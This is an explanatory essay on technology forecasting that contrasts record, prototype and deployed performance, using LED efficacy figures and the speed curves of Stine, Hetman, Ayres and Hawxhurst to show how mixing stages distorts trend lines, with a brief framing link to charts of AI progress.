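# Record demonstrations and deployed performance in technology forecasting: the speed curves of the 1960s and the curves of AI progress

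## What a performance curve plots, and the stages from laboratory to wide use

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines and techniques will be able to do in the future. It took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, much of it for military planning. One of its simplest tools is the performance curve, which plots one measure of a technology's performance against time. The forecaster marks past results, fits a line to them and extends it. The best-known curves of the period showed speed, joining record flights, prototypes, military aircraft and spacecraft in a single rising line. A reader could easily take the extension of that line as a forecast of how people would travel. Many charts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same form, plotting the best score of any system against its date. How much a reader can learn about ordinary use from such a curve depends on what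 each point represents.

### Records and averages: the example of the light bulb

Light bulbs are a convenient example because one number, lumens per watt (lm/W), describes much of what people want from them. It is the amount of visible light a lamp gives, in lumens, for each watt of electrical power it draws.

In March 2014 Cree, an American maker of light-emitting diodes (LEDs), announced a white LED that produced 303 lumens per watt (lm/W), according to *Cree breaks 300lm/W efficacy barrier for white LEDs* (Semiconductor Today, 2014). This was a record, a single result that exceeds all earlier ones. Cree's previous best, from February 2013, was 276 lm/W. Its earlier records included 231 and then 254 lm/W, according to *Cree Sets New R&D Performance Record with 254 Lumen-Per-Watt Power LED* (Electronic Specifier). On a chart, records form a staircase, and its height on any given day is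 the frontier, the best performance anyone has achieved by then, whatever the cost or conditions. Cree's 303 lm/W LED came from its research laboratory and was tested at a current of 350 milliamperes and standard room temperature. An LED inside a ceiling fitting runs hotter and gives less light for its power.

Demonstrated performance is anything a system has done at least once, whether or not it set a record. Cree and Philips had both built prototype light fittings that reached 200 lm/W, and the U.S. Department of Energy, in its *Multi-Year Program Plan* (2014), took them as proof that this level was feasible. These were complete fittings, with the power supply and optics that a bare LED lacks, so 200 lm/W is a better guide than 303 lm/W to what a lamp might do.

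Deployed performance is what systems in regular use deliver, weighted by how much people use them. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated in *A New DOE Study Characterizes the U.S. Lighting Market* (2017) that American lighting averaged 36 lm/W in 2001, 40 in 2010 and 51 in 2015. The 2015 average was about a sixth of the 2014 record and a quarter of what the prototype fittings had reached.

Deployed performance is also much harder to measure than a record. A record is reported with its test conditions, whereas an average over more than eight billion lamps has to be estimated from surveys, audits and shipment data. An earlier summary from the U.S. Department of Energy (2012) estimated the averages for 2001 and 2010 at 45 and 58 lm/W. The later series differs from it by 18 lm/W for 2010, which is more than the later series' whole improvement from 2001 to 2015. The average also depends on whether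 it is weighted by lamps or by hours of use. Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024), in *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*, estimated that homes held 80% of the lamps in American homes and commercial buildings, but that a lamp at home was on for 1.6 hours a day, against 10.1 hours in a commercial building. Homes therefore accounted for under two fifths of the hours of lamp use, and an average by lamp gives them about twice the weight that an average by hours does.

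An envelope curve covers several technologies at once. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research advisory group AGARD, François Hetman explained that the forecaster plots the life-cycle curve of each successive system that serves the same function, then draws a line touching the tops of all the curves. His own illustration runs from trains to spacecraft. For lamps, the separate curves would cover incandescent, fluorescent and LED lighting. Each curve flattens as its technology matures, but the envelope can keep rising if a new system takes over before the old one reaches its limits. Hetman reported that most authors thought the method particularly suitable for forecasting, but he had some doubt about its progress because the same examples had kept appearing in the literature for a decade.

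Joining the curves of successive technologies can be awkward, even in the lamp example. When a Cree research project reached 74 lm/W, the U.S. Department of Energy, in *Advances in Chip Technology, Packaging Enable White LED Breakthroughs*, described the result as on par with fluorescent systems and more than four times as efficient as incandescent ones. That would be a natural place for the envelope to pass from fluorescent lamps to LEDs, but it would join a laboratory result to lamps already in use in offices.

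Hetman used a separate term, "state of the art", for the best technology implemented outside the laboratory in a given period. In his account, implementation requires economic or market feasibility as well as technical feasibility, so a change in the market can advance the state of the art without a new record. For example, LED lamps to replace a 60-watt bulb cost as little as $10 by 2014. A price cut like that changes what people can sensibly install without any improvement in the best laboratory performance.

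### Seven levels of forecast

The date of a point is as ambiguous as its performance value. The usual method, as *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) describes it, is to choose a measure of performance and plot it against time, for example the year when the technology first appeared. But a lamp may appear in a laboratory years before it appears in a shop.

James Bright, an American writer on technology management, edited the papers of a 1967 conference as a book, and a scheme adapted from Bright (1968), in *Technological forecasting for industry and government*, became a standard way to sort this out. Hetman printed it with the complaint that people's expectations about science, engineering, diffusion and social effects are "loosely and thoughtlessly intermingled". Analysts should first decide which of seven levels their forecast addresses:

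1. Scientists will acquire a certain knowledge of nature.
2. Someone will demonstrate a new technical capability in the laboratory.
3. Engineers will apply the capability to a full-scale prototype, in a field trial.
4. The technology will enter its first operational use, or go on sale.
5. People will adopt it widely, as measured by units in use, output or sales.
6. Certain social and economic consequences will follow from its use.
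7. Future economic, political, social and technical conditions will require a certain new capability.

In the last of these, unlike in the others, the forecaster starts from a future need and works back to the technology. Only levels 2 to 5 matter for a performance curve. From here on, "stage" means a system's position on that path.

Cree's 303 lm/W belongs to level 2 and the 200 lm/W fittings to level 3. A lower figure at a later stage can be more significant. When Cree passed 65 lm/W, the U.S. Department of Energy, in *White LED Benchmark of 65 Lumens Per Watt Achieved*, called the result particularly significant because it came from a pre-production chip in the same package as one of Cree's commercial products, rather than from a laboratory device.

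Level 4 depends on details that a record does not capture. In 2014, the efficacy record was 303 lm/W and 60-watt LED replacements were cheap, but according to the U.S. Department of Energy, LED replacements for the ordinary 100-watt bulb were still not widely available. Someone who wanted a bright lamp for a living room gained little from the record.

Wide adoption, level 5, can be measured by units in use, output or sales, and these can give very different answers. Industry analysts whom the department cited put LEDs at 18% of the world's lighting revenue in 2013 but only about 3% of lamps sold, and their estimates of the number sold differed by a factor of two. In the United States, LEDs made up 1.3% of installed indoor lighting that year and 5.8% of outdoor lighting. LEDs cost more than other lamps, which raises their share of revenue, and old lamps stay in use until they fail or are replaced,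 which holds down the LED share of the installed stock. Lee and colleagues gave that share as 1% in 2010, 8% in 2015 and roughly 48% in 2020, although the 2020 count left out industrial and outdoor lighting, about 5% of the units in 2015. LEDs therefore went from a small minority to nearly half of the lamps in American homes and commercial buildings within about six years of the 303 lm/W record. A forecaster in 2014 would have been wrong to read the record as a description of ordinary lighting or to dismiss it as a laboratory curiosity.

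### Novick and Pardee's rule

Bright's levels separate kinds of forecast. David Novick and Frederick Pardee examined what each point on the chart represents. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the American military, and were concerned with lead time, the years it takes to turn an idea into working equipment. In *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*, Novick and Pardee (1969) observed that forecasters often didn't state what would have happened by the date they plotted. One point might mean that analysis had found no obstacle in physics, another that a factory had completed its first full-scale production. They listed the events that a point could represent, and the right-hand column below matches these to Bright's levels. The match is approximate because Novick and Pardee had components of larger systems in mind.

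| Event | What has happened by the plotted date | Nearest of Bright's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis indicates no violation of known physical law | 1 |
| 2a | Paper studies prove the approach technically feasible | 1 to 2 |
| 2b | A small-scale or short test proves it | 2 |
| 2c | A full-scale, full-duration test proves it | 2 to 3 |
| 2d | Enough full-scale, full-duration tests prove it to give an adequate sample | 2 to 3 |
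| 3 | Engineers have finished the design of the full major subsystem | 3 |
| 4 | A prototype of the complete subsystem has come through thorough testing | 3 |
| 5 | The improvement is part of the total system: on paper (5a), after a first successful test (5b), after the whole test series (5c) | 3 |
| 6 | The redesign for production is complete | 3 to 4 |
| 7 | The production facility is complete | 3 to 4 |
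| 8 | The first units made at quantity rates are ready for delivery | 4 |
| 9 | The technology has gone from technical feasibility to commercial profitability | 4 to 5 |

Novick and Pardee wanted forecasters to choose one event as the standard, plot it throughout, and clearly flag any exception. They also wanted every chart to use the same standard period so that planners could compare technical areas.

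They thought that in many cases the most logical event to plot was 2d, the point at which a statistically adequate programme of full-scale tests has shown that the approach works, because from then on a systems engineer can include the technology in a new design. Plotting 2d is sensible for planners deciding which research to fund. It is also a stricter standard than plotting a record, since one good result is not an adequate sample.

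It is still a long way from adoption. Between 2d and delivery, the table lists a subsystem design, a prototype, integration, a production redesign and a factory. It has no entry for wide use, because event 9 requires only that the product make money, which it can do in a small market. Novick and Pardee used the gear-shift to illustrate how long the remaining stages can take. Around 1920 two American makes, Mitchell and Premier, already offered push-button or automatic gear-shifts, but about twenty-five years passed before the idea reached passenger cars in general. They presented this as something older readers might remember, so it is an example of a lag and not an estimate of how long lags usually are. (From here on, the lag is the number of years between the frontier reaching a level of performance and deployed systems reaching it.) They also left organisational and administrative delay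 out of their suggestions, although they recognised that it mattered. They pointed out that even an office building, which is made from standard steel and ready-mixed concrete, takes two or three years or more from bids to completion.

Because a projection depends on funding, they also suggested that forecasters state how the result would change if funding doubled each year or fell by half, and how likely the technology was to beat the projection or fall short of it by 25%. They preferred a single variable where one could adequately represent progress, and seldom more than three or four, but the characteristic that determines the rate of progress may change. In aircraft design, it may be thrust over one range of speeds and the heat resistance of materials at higher ones.

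### What happens when a line mixes stages

Suppose a forecaster plots the average efficacy of installed lighting in the United States in 2010, 40 lm/W, and then, lacking a later average, adds Cree's 2014 record of 303 lm/W. The line rises more than sevenfold in four years, but neither series rose nearly that fast. The installed average grew by a little over a quarter between 2010 and 2015, and the record grew by about a tenth in the thirteen months to March 2014.

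Suppose the frontier grows at a steady exponential rate *g*, and deployed systems follow the same path *L* years behind. A line that starts at a deployed system and ends at a record *T* years later then covers *T* + *L* years of growth in only *T* years of the chart, so its apparent growth rate is *g* × (1 + *L*/*T*). With a lag of 20 years and a chart that covers 40, the line rises 1.5 times as fast as either series. A line that starts at a record and ends at a product in regular use is too flat for the same reason. If the stages alternate in no particular order, the slope may be about right by luck, but a forecaster who extends the line still cannot tell whether it predicts one device on a bench, a product in a catalogue, or the thing most people own.

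The stage to plot therefore depends on who will use the curve. A research planner who wants to know what is possible can use records, though event 2d is better. A builder choosing lamps needs level 4, the best product on sale at a tolerable price. An electricity company estimating demand needs level 5, with the hours of use included, and a curve of records is nearly useless to it on its own.

A forecaster can cover two stages at once by treating them separately. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 plan estimated the electricity that LED lighting would save in 2025 by assuming that fittings would reach 200 lm/W and, separately, that LEDs would by then supply about 60% of the country's light, measured in lumen-hours. Prototypes had already reached 200 lm/W, but the plan allowed about eleven years for fittings to match them. Estimating the national savings also required the forecast of adoption.

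## How the speed curves of the 1950s and 1960s were built

The speed curves did not include a separate forecast of adoption. One of the earliest dates from 1953. According to G. Harry Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), members of the U.S. Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it to convince people that space flight was becoming a reality and that the Air Force should get moving. Stine was a rocket engineer who had worked at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico and also wrote science fiction. The piece is an excerpt from his longer essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative".

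According to Stine, the curve allowed officers to predict in 1953 that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Orbital velocity, about 17,400 miles per hour (mph), is the speed at which an object circles the Earth just above the atmosphere. Escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, is the speed it needs to leave the Earth for good. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959. If Stine's account is accurate, the forecast was very good, but he published the account eight years after the forecast, when both events had already happened. He worked closely with Colonel William Davis, a former chief of the office, so he was well placed to know about the forecast, but he was also close to the people he was praising.

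Expert opinion at the time was much more cautious about space flight. Judith Merril, who reprinted Stine's essay in an anthology, introduced it with a list of predictions made after Sputnik:

| Source and date of the prediction | First person in space | First space station | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, director of the Fels Planetarium, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | About 2000 |
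| *Look* magazine, start of 1958 | 1970 to 1980 | None given | 1990s |
| Stine, about the same time | 1967 | 1970 | None given |
| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | By the end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967 to 1969 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

The curve's forecast can't be compared directly with the experts' forecasts, because the Air Force prediction concerned any vehicle and the dates in the table concern people. *Look* compiled both of its timetables by pooling informed opinion, and the second, made after two years of launches, was almost exactly right. So the experts were slow to believe in space flight, but they corrected themselves quickly once they had evidence.

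### The points on Stine's curve

To draw a speed curve, the forecaster first chooses a function, the job that all the machines on the chart do. Stine chose a very broad one, plotting the speeds that "manned devices" had achieved and allowing unmanned ones as well. The forecaster then looks up the highest speed each kind of vehicle had reached by various dates.

The table below lists Stine's points. The last column gives the stage of each one at its plotted date. Stine did not give figures for spacecraft speeds or dates for the uncrewed flights, so those entries come from the historical record. Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 660 mph at high altitude.

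| Date | What moved | Speed | Stage at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | A person walking | 4 mph | Ordinary use |
| 30,000 BC | A person running | 10 mph | A short burst |
| About 2000 BC | A horse and rider | 30 mph | The horse's maximum |
| 1800 | A ship | 40 mph | A maximum |
| 1830 | Stephenson's locomotive | 10 mph | Commercial service |
| 1903 | An aeroplane | 30 mph | Prototype |
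| 1905 | The Pennsylvania Special, a passenger train | 128 mph | Record |
| 1920s | An aeroplane | 200 mph | Record |
| Late 1930s | An aeroplane | 500 mph | Record |
| 1947 | An aeroplane | Mach 1 | Experimental aircraft, record |
| 1952 | An aeroplane | Mach 2 | Experimental aircraft, record |
| 1957 | An uncrewed satellite | 17,400 mph | Space |
| 1959 | An uncrewed probe | 25,000 mph | Space |
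| 1961 | A crewed spacecraft | 17,400 mph | Space; still a forecast when Stine wrote |

Only two of the fourteen points, the walker and the 1830 locomotive, show how people ordinarily travelled. Of the nine points after 1830, the Pennsylvania Special comes closest, since it was a scheduled train with passengers on board, but its 128 mph was a peak, not its usual speed. Some of the figures are also doubtful. Forty miles per hour looks far too high for a sailing ship of 1800. Under Novick and Pardee's rule that every point on a chart should mark the same event, this list would have become several curves.

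The choice of function, meaning what the curve measures, matters as much as the choice of points. A speed curve could track the fastest people or the fastest vehicles of any kind. For most of history the choice made little difference, because nearly every fast vehicle carried a driver. But by 1957 the fastest object on the chart was Sputnik 1, an uncrewed satellite, and the choice mattered a great deal. Stine noticed that the two curves had begun to separate, since uncrewed vehicles had reached escape velocity before anyone had gone into orbit.

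Much of the curve's acceleration comes from this change. Between the 1920s and 1952, the highest speed on Stine's list rose from 200 mph to Mach 2, a six- to sevenfold increase in about a quarter of a century. It then rose thirteenfold in five years, from a piloted aeroplane to an uncrewed satellite. A curve that covered only crewed vehicles would have taken nine years, until 1961, to rise by the same amount. That growth is still very fast, but much slower than the growth on Stine's list.

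### The scale of the chart

On ordinary graph paper, a curve like Stine's lies almost flat for thousands of years and then shoots upwards. Forecasters therefore usually plot speed on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 10 to 100 mph takes up as much space as 100 to 1,000. Speed that grows by a constant percentage every year makes a straight line on this scale, which the forecaster can extend with a ruler.

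Stine's curve still bent upwards on logarithmic paper, which means that the percentage growth rate was increasing. He then plotted speed on a logarithmic scale against time on a "reverse-log" scale, and reported that the curve turned upwards even then.

A reverse-log scale measures time by the number of years left before a chosen end date. The stretch from 100 years before that date to 10 years before it gets as much room as the stretch from 10 years to 1. If speed is also plotted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line has the formula *v* = *A*/(*T* − *t*)^*k*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is the year, *T* is the end date, and *A* and *k* are constants. The growth rate is *k*/(*T* − *t*). If *k* is 1, the speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it doubles between 100 and 50 years before the end date and again between 50 and 25. At the end date, the formula gives an infinite speed.

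The person who draws the chart has to choose *T*, and the choice affects the curve's shape. If the data follow the formula exactly but the chart uses an end date that is too late, the points will bend upwards, as Stine described. An upward bend on this paper may therefore reflect the choice of end date as much as anything about vehicles.

A small change in the assumed shape of the line can move a forecast by decades. Stine wrote that most laymen assumed progress would level off from the present, while scientists assumed a constant slope. He and other science-fiction writers had used a simple exponential, and had generally put space flight at around 1975 and a landing on the Moon or a trip to Mars at around the turn of the century. The Air Force officers had looked at the same history of transport but used a line that curved upward more steeply, and had arrived at 1957 for space flight. Their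 line was right about the next few years, and Stine took this as a reason to trust it for the next twenty.

From his own extension of the line, he predicted that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", and added that it could happen sooner. He admitted that he had no idea how, but inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be on the way, probably within a few years.

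### Joining the S-curves

Stine justified drawing one curve across many technologies on the grounds that the speed of each new kind of vehicle rose quickly and then levelled off as it approached a practical limit. Each jump in speed came from a new device that worked on a new principle. The combined curve could therefore keep getting steeper even though every curve inside it flattened.

The envelope procedure that Hetman described starts from the life-cycle curves of individual systems. Each curve is S-shaped, with slow early progress, a fast middle period and a plateau. The envelope drawn over these curves is often a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth, but Hetman expected that it too would eventually flatten into an S.

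The procedure assumes that technological development has a kind of inertia, so that the rate of progress carries on from one system to the next, and that technology changes by continuous substitution, with each new system taking over from the last. In Hetman's view, the main advantage of the envelope is that it avoids the saturation that spoils a forecast based on one technology. In 1940, someone who studied only propeller aircraft would have forecast a plateau, because propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound. Someone who extended the envelope would have forecast higher speeds without considering jets or rockets.

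The speed envelope in Hetman's report runs from 1750 to 2000. It passes through the pony express, trains and cars, then aircraft with piston engines and with gas turbines, then missiles, then chemical rockets at satellite and escape velocity, and finally nuclear rockets and interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft. The ten systems were at very different stages when the report came out in 1977:

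- The pony express was a commercial mail service that had closed more than a century earlier.
- Trains, cars, piston aircraft and jet aircraft were in ordinary use. The aircraft curves also include military machines, which flew much faster than airliners.
- Missiles were military and carried no passengers.
- Chemical rockets and interplanetary craft belonged to space programmes, which had carried a few dozen people.
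- Nuclear rockets had run on test stands but had never flown.
- Interstellar craft of the kind that the chart projected did not exist.

Large numbers of ordinary people had used four of the ten, all in the lower part of the chart. Nearly all air passengers still flew below the chart's Mach 1 line, because supersonic airliners had only just entered service and carried very few people. The upper half of the envelope consists of speeds that governments had reached a few times, followed by speeds that nobody had reached.

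The envelope is still accurate as a curve of the frontier, because missiles and rockets did reach those speeds. But the second assumption, that each system takes over from the one before it, does not hold for this part of the chart. Jet airliners replaced propeller airliners, and cars replaced horses. Missiles were faster than airliners but did not replace them, because they did not carry passengers. The line continues in this part of the chart only because missiles and rockets reached higher speeds.

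### Macrovariables and microvariables

By the late 1960s technological forecasting had its own manuals. *Technological forecasting in perspective* (Jantsch, 1967) surveyed the field's techniques and organisation for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Robert Ayres, an American analyst who did much to develop envelope forecasting, published *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* in 1969. *Net Technical Assessment* (Hawxhurst, 1974), a study for the U.S. Defense Department on how to compare American and Soviet technology, drew heavily on Ayres's charts and terms.

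Ayres called the overall trend of a capability a macrovariable, and the trend of each approach to it a microvariable. For speed, the macrovariable is the envelope, and the curve for piston aircraft is one of the microvariables. Hawxhurst's example is the strength of aircraft materials. Wood, steel, aluminium and composites each have their own curve of strength per unit of weight, and the macrovariable is the long-term trend across all of them.

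Extending the microvariable for the current approach assumes only "a little more and a little better", and Hawxhurst regarded the resulting forecast as a lower limit on what would be possible. The macrovariable also allows for one approach replacing another, which Ayres and the physicist Gerald Holton called escalation. A macrovariable forecast gives a level of performance and a date without specifying which invention will achieve it. Planners could list some possible inventions, but the forecast did not depend on any one of them.

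The practical advice is therefore to define the problem broadly. Hawxhurst warned that the more planners ask about camshafts and piston sizes, the less attention they have left for the rotary engine, the diesel and the turbine. In Hawxhurst's account, almost all major advances come from entirely new systems that nobody could have found by taking the old system apart and forecasting its components.

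Extending a smooth curve through future inventions is wishful thinking if those inventions are unpredictable. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) argued that many breakthroughs were foreseeable in principle, disagreeing with economists who held that research spending could be expected to produce something useful but that nobody could tell what. Inventors often arrive at the same invention independently. In the best-known case, Alexander Graham Bell of Boston and Elisha Gray of Chicago filed papers for the telephone at the U.S. Patent Office on the same day in 1876. If several people can see an opportunity, a forecaster may be able to see it too.

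Ayres also offered a reason for the S-shape. Progress in a field stops at a barrier, such as the lack of a strong enough material or an engine with enough power for its weight. When someone overcomes the barrier, new possibilities open up, and early research yields large gains. The gains then shrink as researchers exhaust those possibilities, until they reach the next barrier. On this account, each microvariable covers the period between one breakthrough and the next barrier.

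This is a good defence of the idea that a capability will keep improving, but a weaker defence of putting a date on the improvement. Ayres conceded that the exact timing of breakthroughs was very difficult to predict, and argued that progress would be much smoother than it is if the chance of success really depended only on research spending. A smooth envelope does not show these jumps or the waits between them. The wait before a breakthrough can last decades, and a forecaster partway along a plateau cannot tell from the line how much of it remains.

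### Limits, costs and badly chosen measures

Hawxhurst wrote that extending macrovariable trends had given good approximations so long as the forecaster respected the trends of the underlying microvariables and any theoretical limit. The speed of light is such a limit on speed, but the maximum energy in a pound of chemical fuel is not a limit on bombs, because bombs can use nuclear reactions instead. Treating the limit of one technology as a limit on every technology that serves the same function is as serious a mistake as ignoring a true limit.

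Hawxhurst made this point with two plots of the same speed data, one labelled "an invalid forecast" and the other "a valid forecast". The invalid version plots speed in a way that makes the curve rapidly approach an asymptote, a line it never crosses. Hawxhurst's remedy, which he credited to Ayres, was to express the measure relative to its theoretical limit. Stine's forecast omitted this step. The speed of light is about 670 million mph, so a curve that reaches "near-infinite" speed in 1982 has passed a physical limit. Stine knew that his curve gave no mechanism, but he took this as a sign that a breakthrough was coming rather than a reason to doubt the curve.

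A trend can also stop well before any physical limit. One of Ayres's charts shows the energy of particle accelerators, machines that drive subatomic particles to very high speeds for research. The curves for successive designs, from electrostatic generators through cyclotrons to synchrotrons, overlap much as those for vehicles do. Hawxhurst extended their envelope, which pointed to machines of about a million MeV (million electron-volts) in the early 1970s, but nobody had built one by 1974. Hawxhurst attributed this to cost, claiming that the accelerators of the day cost a significant fraction of a gross national product. That must be an exaggeration for any single machine, but a lack of funding can still keep a physically possible accelerator from being built, and the chart does not show budgets.

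Hawxhurst's most instructive example is a chart of the explosive energy of a single weapon, from gunpowder shells through the largest bombs of the Second World War and the Hiroshima bomb to hydrogen bombs and a Soviet weapon of about 60 megatons. The line climbs steeply for centuries, and the chart marks an "effective limit of utility" near the top. Hawxhurst thought explosive energy was a poor measure because a larger explosion concentrates more energy in the same place. Military planners want to know how large an area a weapon affects for a given weight, and the record bomb is not especially good by that measure.

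The same criticism applies to the speed curve. Speed matters to a traveller up to a point, but so do the ticket price, the distance to the airport and safety. A curve of top speed leaves these out, just as the bomb chart leaves out the area affected. Hawxhurst advised tying the measure to a mission, meaning what someone wants to do with the machine. For travel, one such measure might be door-to-door time at a price that most people can pay.

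### The S-curve for combat aircraft

Hetman's report also has a chart for a single technology, American combat aircraft, which begins in the 1920s and gives two forecasts. One extends the exponential trend, and the other is an S-curve that approaches orbital velocity, 17,400 mph. The chart labels the S-curve a biological analogy because the same curve describes the growth of a population with limited food.

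The formula for the S-curve is *y* = *L*/(1 + *a*e^(−*bx*)), where *y* is the speed and *L* is the limit, 17,400 mph. The other constants are hard to make out in surviving copies of the report, but they appear to be *a* = 140 and *b* = 0.652, with *x* counted in decades from 1920. These values give speeds of about 120 mph in 1920, 450 mph in 1940 and 1,540 mph in 1960. The 1960 speed is a little over Mach 2, which the fastest fighters of that year could reach, so this reading of the constants is plausible, though not certain.

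With these constants, the S-curve gives about 4,600 mph for 1980 and about 9,900 mph for 2000. It reaches half of the limit, 8,700 mph, in about 1996. At low speeds it is very close to an exponential that doubles every 10.6 years. In 1960 the exponential gives about 1,690 mph, less than a tenth above the S-curve. By 1980 it is more than a third above, and in 1996 it passes orbital velocity.

Past data could not tell a forecaster of the 1960s whether to believe the exponential or the S-curve, because the two separate only after the data end, where the S-curve's assumed limit takes effect. That limit, orbital velocity, is a reasonable ceiling for a vehicle that has to stay near the Earth, since a faster one would climb away unless something held it down, but it was not the limit that mattered. American fighters of 1980 could fly at about Mach 2.5, roughly 1,650 mph, which is little more than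 a third of the speed the S-curve gives. The exponential gives a higher speed still.

Hetman found some of these analogies, particularly the biological ones, far-fetched, although they could remind analysts that development has natural stages. He objected to their implication that each technology has a life of its own, governed by an internal law of regular growth. He advised forecasters to "get behind the trend" by identifying the factors that had produced it and watching for changes in them. For combat aircraft, that would have meant asking why air forces had wanted more speed and whether they would continue to want it.

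### Capability or travel?

The criticism that forecasters confused what a few vehicles could do with how people would travel is fairer for some of them than for others.

The Air Force officers of 1953, as Stine described them, predicted only that a vehicle would reach a certain speed by a certain date. They designed their curve to persuade the Air Force to act, but they made no claim about passengers. Ayres's macrovariable is likewise a trend in capability. In 1987 he explicitly distinguished a capability from its use, noting that many years passed between the Wright brothers' first successful prototype and an aircraft ready for the market. Hetman similarly distinguished a technological capability from the best implemented technology. His report and Hawxhurst's each include a chart that plots transport aircraft on a separate line from combat aircraft, which is the proper way to show two stages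 together.

Hawxhurst's study is less consistent. When it compares the United States with the Soviet Union in 167 areas of technology, it counts leads in knowledge separately from leads in application. But the vertical axis of its general diagram of a technology forecast shows the degree of "technological knowledge or application". A reader who learned the method from that diagram would have no reason to ask whether a given point stood for knowledge or application.

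Stine made both kinds of claim. His 1982 prediction is a forecast of capability, since it concerns what crewed vehicles would be able to do. He also knew that practical devices come later than theory and experimental hardware, but he asserted that this delay was shrinking. He offered to bet that it would be much shorter for the next space drive than it had been for the aeroplane or the ballistic missile, though he gave no figures for it. In effect, he predicted that the gap between a record and ordinary use would soon stop mattering.

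He was less careful with his other curves. To show how much energy people could control, he compared a feudal baron's serfs with the engine in an ordinary reader's car, both of which were in use. He then added nuclear reactors, which no individual controlled, and concluded that by 1981 a single man would control as much energy as the sun produces. This confuses stages, because the curve starts with what an ordinary person has, continues with what a government can build, and is then extended to describe an ordinary person again.

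He applied the same method to life expectancy, which is a population average rather than a record. His curve implied that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. A record and an average can both rise for a long time, but for different reasons, and extending both curves to infinity ignores that difference.

Stine's circle had some awareness of the problem. Merril's introduction mentions another article by Stine, which set out Davis's view that a practical system of transport must be "suitable for an aged grandmother visiting her grandchildren". Almost none of the later points on the speed curve would pass that test. If Stine had applied it to each of them, his curve would have shown the speed of ordinary travel.

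### Later judgements

In 1982 the fastest crewed vehicle in service was the Space Shuttle, which flew at orbital velocity. The crewed speed record was still just under 25,000 mph, set by Apollo astronauts returning from the Moon. Stine did not withdraw his argument. Three years after the forecast date, he returned to the subject in the magazine *Analog* with *State of the Art* (Stine, 1985), subtitled "Science Fiction is Still Too Conservative!"

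Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a message to a mailing list about the future of technology, recommended the 1961 article as both a classic and a warning. He called the speed graph dramatic and the prediction deeply flawed, but thought Stine might be more right than wrong in outline. He saw in the article many of the ideas behind the "singularity", the notion that technological progress will accelerate beyond human ability to follow it. He also credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power, although Stine's suggestion that computers might match the brain's number of circuits by 1970 rested on a guess about the brain. In *Re: PREDICTION*, Damien Broderick (1996) replied that he had recently asked Stine about the forecasts, which Broderick considered absurd. Stine did not back down and answered with the title of the later article.

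Sullivan's complaint is different from the charge of conflation. The speed forecast failed as a forecast of capability, regardless of whether it applied to passengers. Even a consistent curve of record speeds for crewed vehicles would have gone wrong if someone had extended it to infinity. Plotting only vehicles in regular use would not prevent that mistake, and a forecaster who respects every physical limit can still mislead people about ordinary travel.

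Some forecasters thought that envelope curves might reveal breakthroughs in advance. Hetman was less sure, and he complained that the same examples were being recycled. His own report recycles them too. Its speed envelope includes many of the same systems as the one in Hawxhurst's study three years earlier, and its chart of combat and transport aircraft is one that Hawxhurst credited to Ayres. Repeated examples are poor evidence because authors tend to reprint the curves that look convincing. A fair test would have required a list of envelope forecasts recorded in advance, including failures such as the million-MeV accelerator. The man who reported the speed curve's best-known success, the prediction of orbit for 1957, did so after the fact and then used the same curve to predict near-infinite speed.

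## The same decades plotted from vehicles in regular use

The table in this section covers the century from 1920, with a separate column for each of the stages that Stine mixed. It tracks the fastest flight yet made in a crewed aircraft, the fastest aircraft type in squadron service, the cruising speed of a long-haul airliner, and the average speed of all passenger travel in the United States. It leaves out spacecraft.

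### Where the figures come from

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies aviation records, ratified most of the record speeds at the time. The exceptions are flights by rocket-powered research aircraft, which did not count as official records. The 1960 figure comes from NASA's *Hypersonic Research Program* (2002), which puts the limit of the research aircraft before the X-15 at Mach 3.2, or about 2,100 mph.

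Squadron speeds are harder to find. For 1950 and 1960, the table uses FAI records set by the F-86A Sabre and the F-106 Delta Dart, which were then in or entering squadron service. Both figures are on the high side, because a pilot trying for a record flies faster than a squadron pilot normally would. The 1920 figure comes from Hetman's S-curve for American combat aircraft. For 1940 that curve gives 450 mph, which is too close to the world record of 469 mph, set the year before by a specially built racing machine, to be useful. The table therefore leaves 1930 and 1940 blank.

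The airliner speeds come from *Technological Change in Transport* (Harris, 1979), which lists cruising speeds by the year each type entered service, when it was not yet common. The Boeing 707, which cruised at 545 mph, arrived in 1959, but jets accounted for only about 2% of the flying hours of Canada's two main airlines in 1960. Their share was 78% in 1970 and 100% in 1975. For 1960 the table therefore uses the Douglas DC-6B, a piston-engined airliner from 1951, and for the other decades it also uses types that had been in service for several years.

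Nakicenovic (1987), in *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.*, gave higher speeds than Harris for two of the aircraft. He put the DC-3 at about 350 km/h (217 mph), while Harris listed it at 180 mph. He put the Boeing 747 at about 1,000 km/h (620 mph), while Harris thought it was little faster than the first jets. Nakicenovic's figures are round and may be closer to top speeds. The table uses Harris's speeds and takes from Nakicenovic only the remark that the newer jets all flew at about the same speed.

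Average travel speed has to be estimated, because nobody measured it over the whole century. *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998) reviewed travel surveys from about a dozen countries and concluded that people, rich or poor, spend about an hour a day travelling. If that is right, the number of miles a person travels in a day is roughly their average speed in miles per hour. Americans averaged 38.7 miles a day in 1995, 36.9 in 2001 and 36.1 in 2009, according to surveys in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Daily Passenger Travel* (2015).

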